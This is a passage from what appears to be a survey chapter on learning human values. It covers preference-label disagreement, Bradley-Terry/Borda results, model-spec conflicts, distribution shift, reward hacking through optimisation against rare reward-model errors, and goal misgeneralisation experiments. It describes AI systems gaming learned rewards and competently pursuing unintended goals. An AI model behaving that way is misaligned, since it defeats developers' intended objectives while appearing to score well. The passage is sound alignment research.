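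The psychiatrists' ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where one would most want experts to agree, and least about ADHD. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to clinical work. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed the person's culture. Averaging their ratings could produce a compromise that none of them would endorse.

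Three raters are enough to show that such disagreement exists, but too few to show how common it is among psychiatrists. Part of the gap may also arise because some raters are stricter than others. A psychiatrist who rates every answer a point lower than a colleague would still choose the same answer in every pair, so pairwise comparisons would remove that difference while still showing disagreement about how directive a response to a suicidal person should be.

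Neither study reports how much of the disagreement persists when the same people judge the same pair again, but one could calculate this share with Saravanan and colleagues' formula. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time. If different people had disagreed about the same pairs a hypothetical 40% of the time, only a fifth of that disagreement would have been persistent. A dataset can therefore look deeply divided when most of the disagreement comes from people being inconsistent in their own judgments.

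### When there is no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether labels reflect real preferences, partly because a 1964 study by Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later survey researchers found that answers change a lot when people can answer "don't know".

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference, and it carries no information about values. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it carries some information about values. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty task or from an annotator misreading the task. A genuine preference stays fairly stable across occasions and wordings.

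In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores for similar material differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, this happened in 36% of 673 pairs. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

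The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person had given widely different ratings to an identical exchange. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall, since every case involved inconsistent ratings. The researchers also relied on the content of the exchange to classify cases. For example, they counted unstable ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, but the person may have been careless.

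Less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which helps explain why removing the least consistent ones flipped the majority verdict on so many prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily right. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may be an artefact of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering improves reward models.

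They also consider the objection that a more flexible noise model could absorb the inconsistency. They accept that such models exist, but reply that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, such as discarding non-attitudes and rewriting faulty questions. Another objection is that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a learner can use. They agree, provided that the variation comes from legitimate considerations and not from wording or answer order. A further objection is that people were just inattentive. They reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. This rules out the crudest inattention, but a rater can pass a check and still skim the next item.

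Annotators' reading behaviour can also show indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people who went back and forth at least twice between two answers disagreed with other annotators more often, while people who reread the text agreed more often. These are correlations, and hard pairs could cause both the back-and-forth and the disagreement. But reading records are cheaper to collect than repeated labels and could help a team decide which pairs to ask about again.

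### What a standard learner does with a divided population

The standard method fits one reward function, even though Liu and colleagues' statistical survey describes the feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. The resulting scores can hide disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict ratings on a five-point scale. On average, its scores for two answers differed by 1.57 points when people agreed which was better and by 1.22 points when they disagreed.

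*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what these scores mean. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the learner's input, such as the labeller's identity, the criterion they applied, a fact only they can see, or a lapse of judgement.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which content they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Suppose 80% of customers lose one point by reading about the grants and 20% gain twenty. Mentioning the grants then adds 3.2 points on average, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving them out.

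Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry learner ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, and a learner that can give each answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite if one answer always wins.

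The result follows because, leaving aside the small penalty, the best-fitting scores make the total of each answer's predicted win rates equal the total of its observed win rates. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted total. The answer with the highest observed total therefore gets the highest score, whichever rivals it beats.

### Three answers and two groups

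Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes a mistake. The table shows the share of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. Dividing the totals by the number of answers would give the Borda counts without changing the order. The Bradley-Terry model, fitted to these shares without the penalty, scores B about 0.3 points above A and so predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because no set of scores can reproduce all three splits.

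Labels for all three pairs can rule out explanations that labels for one pair cannot. If everyone ranked the answers A, B, C and 40% of labels were random errors, B would beat C by only 60 to 40, but the preference for B over C is unanimous. Errors that become rarer as the gap in value grows don't explain the pattern either. A would be further ahead of C than B is, so it should beat C more reliably than B does, and it doesn't. Someone could still explain the pattern by errors that occur only in comparisons with A, but they would need to explain why A is so hard to judge.

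If everyone has a fixed ranking without ties, these three splits identify the two groups. Everyone must put B above C, which leaves only the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. Only A-B-C puts A above B, so its share must be 60%, the rate at which A beats B. Nobody can hold B-A-C, because A would then beat C more often than it beats B. The remaining 40% must hold B-C-A. Other patterns are less informative. If all three pairs split evenly, for example, half the people may rank the answers A-B-C and half C-B-A, or everyone may be choosing at random.

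The winner depends on more than people's values. C is nobody's first choice, but if the company removes it, A wins by 60 to 40. A also overtakes B if the company shows people A and B together more than twice as often as it shows either of the other pairs. That violates the theorem's condition on how pairs are drawn, which a company could easily do without noticing.

People may also have a reason to lie, which is a known weakness of the Borda count. B wins if the 60% answer honestly. If they instead claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and their first choice, A, wins with 1.2.

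### What comparisons leave out

The Borda count does not directly account for how strongly people feel, which is why the chatbot in the Pell Grant example learns the wrong ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learner does rank answers by their average value if hidden context adds independent random variation to each answer's value, with the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary errors of judgement might meet these requirements, but differences between groups with opposed interests generally won't.

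However, they also show that the learned order can differ from the order of average values even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. In the three-answer example, suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0 points, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. A has the highest average, at 1.8 points against 1 for B, and a majority prefers it to both B and C, but the learner still ranks B first.

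A further theorem shows that no deterministic method of turning comparisons into scores can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited comparisons. Average values are therefore, in general, unidentifiable from comparisons with hidden context. A company that wants to maximise them needs either evidence of how much people care or an assumption about it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. One version estimates a mean and a spread for each answer, while the other estimates the probability of each value on a fixed scale.

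The second version can reproduce the three-answer example exactly. Suppose A is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, while B is always worth 5 and C is always worth 4. Then A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The spread in A's values shows that A is divisive, which a single score would hide. But a high value of 6 for A would fit the comparisons just as well as 10, and it would lower A's average from 6 to 3.6, which is below B's value of 5.

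### Two criteria in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, the collection of human comparisons that Wu used to study random flips. People chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, a request written to trick a chatbot into causing harm. They also measured how often each model's scores matched people's choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

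| Training | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional with fixed scale, both, judged by average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, judged by its low-end estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses a cautious rule that scores each answer near the bottom of its range, at the value it has only a 1% chance of falling below, so an answer that is helpful but dangerous scores badly. The resulting rate was roughly half that of the standard model trained on both kinds of label, though agreement on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The improvement came from the cautious rule, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when judged by its averages. The test measured which answers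 reward models score higher, and a chatbot trained with one might behave differently.

The method also estimates the share of variation in value that the answers themselves explain. A low share is a warning sign, because the share should fall when hidden context matters. In the version with a mean and a spread, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The fixed-scale version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since 0.53 came from the combined labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other, a team needs a comparison with cleaner data to interpret the share. The measure also can't be used to identify the source of hidden context, because random lapses count as hidden context too.

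### When the instructions conflict

In HH-RLHF, the two criteria came from separate instructions, but a single document can also contain conflicting rules. Two labellers who follow it faithfully can then give opposite labels. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts by studying how trained models behave, which is value learning in the second sense.

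They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use. They drew random pairs from the list and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one. They gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how far each response favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged markedly on more than 70,000.

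To connect this divergence with written rules, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published model spec. Three language models judged the responses, and a response failed if at least two found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly. Within the second set, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. From these comparisons, the paper states that joint violations are 5 to 13 times more frequent where models disagree.

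Some of the joint failures involved contradictions in the spec. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous help. If a request has both a legitimate research use and a harmful one, answering can break the second rule and refusing can break the first. Other cases involved vague terms. When a user asked about charging lower prices in poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges thought both broke the rule to take an objective point of view.

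The judges agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge saw no problem because the course contained nothing false. Another thought leaving out two established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. If a company used such judges to label training data, some of the conflict in the labels would come from the wording of the spec.

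Disagreement among models helps show where a spec needs work, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a problem. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, and the researchers argue that this broke rules about presenting any point of view. All five models passed in 17.9% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Joint failure does not prove a contradiction either, since five models can break a clear rule. The share of scenarios in which at least one model failed also rose from 23.9% to 82.1%, so some of the increase in joint failures may only reflect harder requests.

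Zhang and colleagues also note that they took the values from conversations with Claude, which biases the scenarios towards values Claude expresses, and that they relied mainly on Claude models to measure disagreement. They add that models may also diverge because of their pretraining data or other parts of training, so they cannot attribute the differences to gaps in the spec alone.

### Hidden targets and targets that someone must choose

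If everyone prefers answer A and some labels are wrong, there is still a shared preference to learn, though the errors make it harder to identify. But if 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, each group has a preference, but "the answer people prefer" is undefined until someone chooses a rule for combining the rankings, and reasonable rules give different results.

| Rule | Result |
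|---|---|
| Choose the answer that beats every rival in a majority vote | A |
| Choose the answer with the highest Borda count | B |
| Choose an answer that nobody ranks last | B |
| Choose the answer with the highest average value | Depends on how strongly each group feels |
| Give each group its own favourite | A for 60%, B for 40% |

This problem differs from unidentifiability, where the data cannot reveal some fact about people's values. Here, a company could know every person's ranking, and how strongly each person feels, and still have to choose a rule for combining them. Some philosophers would object that there is a correct rule. A utilitarian, for instance, may think that the highest total welfare is the right target whatever the company decides. Even if they are right, the comparisons don't contain the rule, so a learner has to get it from somewhere else.

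Choosing a rule can create an identification problem. If the company decides to maximise average value, the target is definite, but comparisons with hidden context may not identify it. The company therefore needs to choose the rule before it chooses what data to collect. A team that collects a million comparisons and only then decides that strength of feeling matters may have to start again.

The same distinction applies to written instructions. If a rule is vague but its writers meant something definite, asking them will reveal the target. If two rules conflict in a case nobody considered, there may be no intention to discover, and the writers have to decide which rule takes priority.

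People without a settled preference are a harder case. A company could give them more information or time to discuss the question, and many would probably form a view. But different procedures might lead the same person to different views, so the company's choice of procedure would partly determine the preference it then records. Learning people's values is still possible, since many of their preferences are stable.

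## Failures on inputs unlike the training data

A reward model can fail in use even if the company chose a rule for combining people's preferences and collected labels that follow it without error. A learner that infers people's values (value learning in the first sense) relies on judgements people made under particular conditions, and those conditions can change in several ways.

### What can change after training

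The simplest change is in the inputs. In the running example, reviewers might judge answers to schoolbook questions while users ask medical ones. The reviewers would still judge every old pair the same way.

The correct label for the same input can also change over time. Reviewers might like long answers while chatbots are new to them and prefer short ones a year later. The old labels are accurate records of what people preferred then. If 90,000 pairs date from before the change and 10,000 from after it, a learner that pools them will estimate that nine people in ten prefer long answers, although nobody does any more. More data will correct this estimate only if it was collected after the change.

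The order in which people hear persuasive moral arguments may affect the goals they end up with, and a chatbot's answers may change what its users want. A learner that follows people's current choices will adopt every such change, including those its own answers caused. Labels can't determine which of these changes the learner should follow, so someone has to decide.

Fine-tuning a language model against a reward model also causes distribution shift, because it makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised model's answers. It treats this gap as the alignment counterpart of covariate shift, the statistical term for a change in inputs. Researchers call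 it reward hacking when the optimised model produces answers that score highly but fail the intended objective.

### How optimisation finds rare errors

Suppose a reward model gives all answers the same score, except that it wrongly adds three points to the one in 100,000 that contain an odd phrase. Answers with the phrase are useless. As in the earlier example of raters under strain, developers penalise departures from the language model's starting point with strength λ. In theory, the policy that scores best after the penalty multiplies the odds of an answer with the phrase by exp(3/λ).

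| Penalty λ | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of answers with the phrase after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 22,000 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million | 97% |

An error that almost never mattered in the original data can therefore affect nearly all of the output. Testing the reward model beforehand would probably not reveal the error, since a set of 10,000 held-out pairs has about an 82% chance of containing no answer with the phrase.

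Fluri and colleagues described this problem in the subtitle of a 2024 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a forum post that lists the paper, also warns against judging a reward function by its numerical distance from the right one, because two reward functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, one might give an action a thousandth of a point more than its alternative, and the other a thousandth of a point less. The post includes the effect of optimisation pressure among the questions a theory of reward learning should answer. In the table, this effect is very steep between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2.

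New labels help much more if reviewers label the optimised model's answers. With λ = 0.2, they would see the phrase in almost every answer, whereas another 100,000 answers from the original source would contain it about once. The corrected reward model may have other rare errors, so developers may need to repeat the process. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends monitoring how far the language model has moved from its starting point and reading the answers with the most extreme scores.

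### How reward models do on new inputs

Researchers usually measure how well reward models generalise by their accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would get 50%. The measure ignores how wrong a score is, so a phrase that adds three undeserved points to an answer's score would barely affect it.

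The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on prompts and answers that resembled its training data. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. The second change removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. Part of that drop may not be the model's error, since random words can spoil a good answer and change which answer people would prefer.

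The survey also covers the implicit reward models that DPO creates inside a language model. Their accuracy fell by up to 7% on answers from a different language model. This shift is closer to the one that optimisation causes, because fine-tuning also changes the model that writes the answers.

Other results are more encouraging. In one study in the survey, researchers trained reward models only on easy problems and used them to train a language model, which reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a robot reward model that uses camera images and a description of the goal to estimate progress towards it. The model's pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.002 when the descriptions used new wording.

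The robot reward model's developers had trained it on many wordings, so the new ones weren't very different. They considered it harder to predict rewards for closing a drawer when the training examples had only shown drawers being opened. A model that ignored the description and scored how far open the drawer was would have fitted every drawer example in training, but its scores for closing would have been exactly backwards.

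Performance on new inputs also depends on the learner. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two critics, networks that predict how much reward a language model will earn, not what people value. One generates its assessment as text and the other outputs a number directly. On mathematics problems like those in training, the text-generating critic had only a modestly lower squared error. On AIME24, a set of harder problems, its error was less than half the other critic's. A team that tested only on familiar problems would have seen little reason to prefer either critic.

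### Lost competence, thin data and open choices

A system can fail on new inputs because it has lost its competence. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents that do nothing sensible on new inputs from agents that keep their abilities but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate lost competence with a game in which they changed the contrast of the agent's input images. An agent that can no longer make out the obstacles will fail whatever its goal is.

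A reward model can also make a poor estimate because it had little data on similar inputs. If reviewers judged only 20 pairs of medical answers, a few mistakes could shift the scores of such answers by a point or more. This can happen even if the company knows that its reviewers want accuracy.

Finally, a shift can expose a choice that the training data left open. If accurate answers always sounded confident in training, the reward model has learned to reward either accuracy or confidence by the end of training, but the difference is not visible until users ask medical questions for which accurate answers sound uncertain. Explaining this failure requires mentioning two rival hypotheses, while failures from lost competence or thin data can be explained without them.

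A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of the world and a learnt reward model. Improving the world model would make failures caused by incompetence less common. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement would make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

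A bad result is also not enough to show that a system competently pursued a wrong goal. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum discussion, one commenter recalls testing a proposed example and finding that the system sometimes made up facts. The overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it competently pursued a wrong goal. The commenter agreed that competent failures were unusual at the time but did not expect this to remain true once systems became more general and capable.

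### A dead end on the path

Gaps in the training data can make a harmless ambiguity harmful. In the earlier example of potential shaping, R1 gives a walker 10 points for arriving at a goal, while R2 gives 9 points for reaching the halfway point and nothing for the last step. With a discount rate of 0.9, both make the full walk worth 9 points. Suppose the walker always moved on from the halfway point in training, so the data contain no example of staying there. A landslide then blocks the second half of the path, and a walker who reaches the halfway point can neither go on nor turn back.

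| Reward function | First step | Each step stuck at the halfway point | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact R2 | 9 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0 |
| R2 with the missing reward filled in as 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The trip achieves nothing, so it should be worth 0. The exact shaped reward gives this result because the penalty for staying cancels the reward for getting there. But if the learner fills in 0 for the transition it never saw, the trip scores as high as a completed walk. Even if the walker could instead rest at the start for half a point per step, worth 5 in total, walking into the dead end would still score higher under the learnt reward.

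The error comes from the unseen transition, not from the shaping. To recommend resting, the learner would have to fill in a number below about −0.44, and the data give it no reason to do so. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited observation of Boltzmann-rational behaviour does not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. A learner that had settled on R1 and filled in 0 would have chosen correctly by luck.

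This works only if the walker remains at the halfway point. If the task ended there, the walker would never receive the penalty, and the trip would be worth 9 under R2 even with no gap in the data. R2 would then no longer be a shaped version of R1, because the definition of potential shaping in Skalse and colleagues' paper requires the potential to be zero wherever a task ends.

### When the odds change

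In the dead-end example, the new environment contains a transition that never occurred in training. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learnt reward function can also fail when only the probabilities of familiar transitions change. Let τ1 be the transition probabilities in training and τ2 those in use, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state s and action a. Some reward function then gives every action the same expected reward as the true one under τ1, but gives action a in state s an expected reward of L(s, a) under τ2 wherever τ1 and τ2 differ for that state and action.

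In the earlier lottery, for example, red and blue were equally likely, and entering was worth 5 points on average. All the reward functions in the table fit the same behaviour in training. Suppose the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of red once the system is in use.

| Reward for red | Reward for blue | Value of entering at 50 to 50 | Value of entering at 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
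| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 480 | −470 | 5 | 100 |
| −520 | 530 | 5 | −100 |

Suitable rewards can produce any value in the last column, so the behaviour in training does not constrain the value of entering at the new odds. This holds for every data source that can be computed from the expected value of each action in each state, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

In this example, entering can have an extreme value in use only if the rewards are extreme. If a company knows that each colour is worth between 0 and 10 points, then entering is worth between 4 and 6 points at odds of 60 to 40, and between 1 and 9 points at odds of 90 to 10. The theorem allows rewards of any size, but with a credible limit on their size, a small change in the odds can cause only a small error.

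The theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If they can depend only on the current state and action, the reward for entering the lottery is 5 points whichever colour comes up, and the ambiguity disappears. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction is an assumption about the person, which would be false of anyone who cares about the colour. A modeller could instead treat the two outcomes as extra states with their own rewards, but the data may contain nothing about those states.

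### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A shift can also expose which goal a trained system has acquired (value learning in the second sense). According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), Paul Christiano in 2018 distinguished benign generalisation failures, in which the agent becomes incompetent, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended objective. Two 2022 papers, by Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, demonstrated malign failures in trained agents and introduced the term "goal misgeneralisation".

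Shah and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the reward its designers gave it. The coin-collecting agent described earlier had a correct reward, but none of its training levels had a coin in the middle.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment with more varied training in the same game, CoinRun. The researchers trained a series of agents and varied the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents missed the coin less often as that share increased. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, random placement in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the failure, but the experiment did not include smaller shares.

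Friedl and colleagues formally define an agent as misgeneralising if its behaviour is optimal for the right goal on every training distribution but, on new distributions, is optimal for some other goal and very poor for the right one. They derive their theorem about honesty from a more general result, which applies when the same policies are optimal throughout training for both the right goal and another goal that diverges badly from it elsewhere. In that case, a method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training could produce one that misgeneralises.

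Unlabelled examples from the new setting can reveal that training didn't settle which of two goals was intended. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels of the game of the same name, with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent went past it. A second agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards there, and the paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal. Those levels show that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, but not which one earned the reward, so something else in the method must have favoured the coin.

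### Which goals carry over

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what determines which goal an agent learns when its training is consistent with several. They trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. An agent trained this way could have learnt to reach red things, crosses or any object. Twelve agents learnt to reach one object, and another 96 had a second stage of training with a new target. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, running 100 mazes per pair and recording which object the agent reached first.

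The agents' choices were orderly even though they had never seen two objects together in training. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted choices from differences in score, as in the Bradley-Terry model. On pairs they had not used to fit the scores, their predictions of which object an agent reached more often were correct 89.7% of the time. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, which agrees with earlier findings about the same type of network.

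Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after they had learnt to reach a different one. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences. So when the training data doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, the bias that does may come from earlier training as well as from the design of the network.

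Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The model has only a few parameters, but it predicted well for types of training history that they had not used to fit it. This is encouraging because developers who could make such predictions would know before deployment which goal a shift was likely to expose. But the objects in the mazes have two obvious features, and the features of a conversation are much harder to list.

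### Evidence that is present but too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that goal misgeneralisation can persist even when training includes some cases that separate the right goal from the wrong one, if those cases are rare. They consider an agent that trains on many levels, with rewards scaled so that the return on each level lies between 0 and 1. A level is non-discriminating if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. It is C-discriminating if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the right one.

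Let α be the share of C-discriminating levels in training and β the larger share in deployment. The remaining levels are non-discriminating. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training may find a policy that, in deployment, is optimal for the wrong goal and falls more than βC short of the best return for the right one.

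The proof constructs such a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. It loses nothing on non-discriminating levels and at most 1 on each discriminating level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model inductive bias, so the theorem shows only that training may produce this policy.

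The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Regret on a level is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the agent's average regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels there.

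An agent that can see which level it is in could act optimally in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one in use. The share α doesn't appear in this guarantee because the adversary can choose discriminating levels at any frequency.

Regret works better for this purpose than low return. An adversary seeking the lowest return could choose mazes that no agent can solve, which teach the agent nothing. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximise worst-case return can lead to goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little return to any policy.

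### Three mazes

The researchers tested the theory in three types of maze, each with an agent in the role of a mouse. Standard training draws levels at random from a fixed mix. They varied the share of discriminating levels in this mix from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on discriminating levels.

| Maze | Right goal | Wrong goal | Share of discriminating levels below which standard training failed |
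|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |

In the second maze, ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Discriminating levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent that keeps collecting keys wastes time. Below the thresholds, agents did well on ordinary levels and scored highly for the wrong goal on discriminating levels, so their failure was not simply incompetence.

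When α was above zero, the training mix included discriminating levels with correct rewards. At α = 1%, for example, about 1,000 of every 100,000 levels favour the right goal, and one is enough to rule out the wrong goal if the rewards contain no errors. But these levels were too rare to correct the policy, since at α = 1% a correction would raise the average return by at most 0.01. Training for substantially longer made agents only slightly more robust in the dish maze.

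Strictly, such an agent does not meet Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, because its behaviour in training is slightly worse than optimal. Developers could easily overlook such a small shortfall or attribute it to ordinary imperfection.

Regret-based training often succeeded where standard training failed. One method, robust prioritised level replay, stores the levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also randomly edits those levels to create similar ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based method prevented the failure when only 1% of levels were discriminating. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, prevented it in all three mazes at every positive share of discriminating levels the researchers tested.

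To calculate exact regret, the researchers had to solve each maze with a separate algorithm, which is impossible for most real tasks. Their practical alternative treats the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as the best possible return. If an agent always gets a return of 0.2 where 1 is possible, its true regret is 0.8, but its estimated regret is zero. This happened often enough in the maze with keys and chests that ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than standard training.

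The weaker regret-based methods also failed when discriminating levels became rare enough, because they can only repeat or edit levels they have already found. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a discriminating one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mix contained no discriminating levels.

The theory assumes that rewards are correct on the rare levels that matter most, which is hard to ensure for human values. In the running example, reviewers who couldn't check facts chose the confident answer 60% of the time when it conflicted with the accurate one. A method that trained more often on those pairs would reinforce the reviewers' mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future methods treat the right goal as uncertain there.

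They also assume that developers can train on levels that distinguish the two goals once they have identified such levels. This is impossible if every level available before deployment fits both goals. For this case, they cite Trinh and colleagues (2024), whose agent detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation and can accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

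## How to tell which problem a trained system has

When a reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a correct but hedged one, any of the four problems could be the cause. Developers can narrow it down with six tests, because the problems lead to different results on them. Most of the evidence below comes from reward models, which infer what people value (value learning in the first sense). The tests also apply to values that a system acquires itself (the second sense), as in the case at the end of this section.

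### More data of the same kind

The simplest test is to collect more labels from the same source and see whether the failure goes away. If the underdetermination is transient, the failure should disappear once the sample contains enough cases that distinguish between the candidate values. If the failure comes from independent random errors in the labels, it should shrink more slowly. It should persist if the values are unidentifiable from that source, if reviewers share a bias, or if the system fails on inputs that the source never supplies.

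Average accuracy is a poor measure for this test because more labels can raise it by averaging out errors on ordinary pairs, while the model still ranks every confident mistake above the better answer. A team should also track a small set of discriminating cases.

A flat learning curve is weak evidence of unidentifiability. In the earlier calculation based on the formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the learner kept the simpler hypothesis until it had seen about 117,000 examples. A team that went from 10,000 to 100,000 examples would have seen no improvement and might have given up shortly before the learner switched hypotheses.

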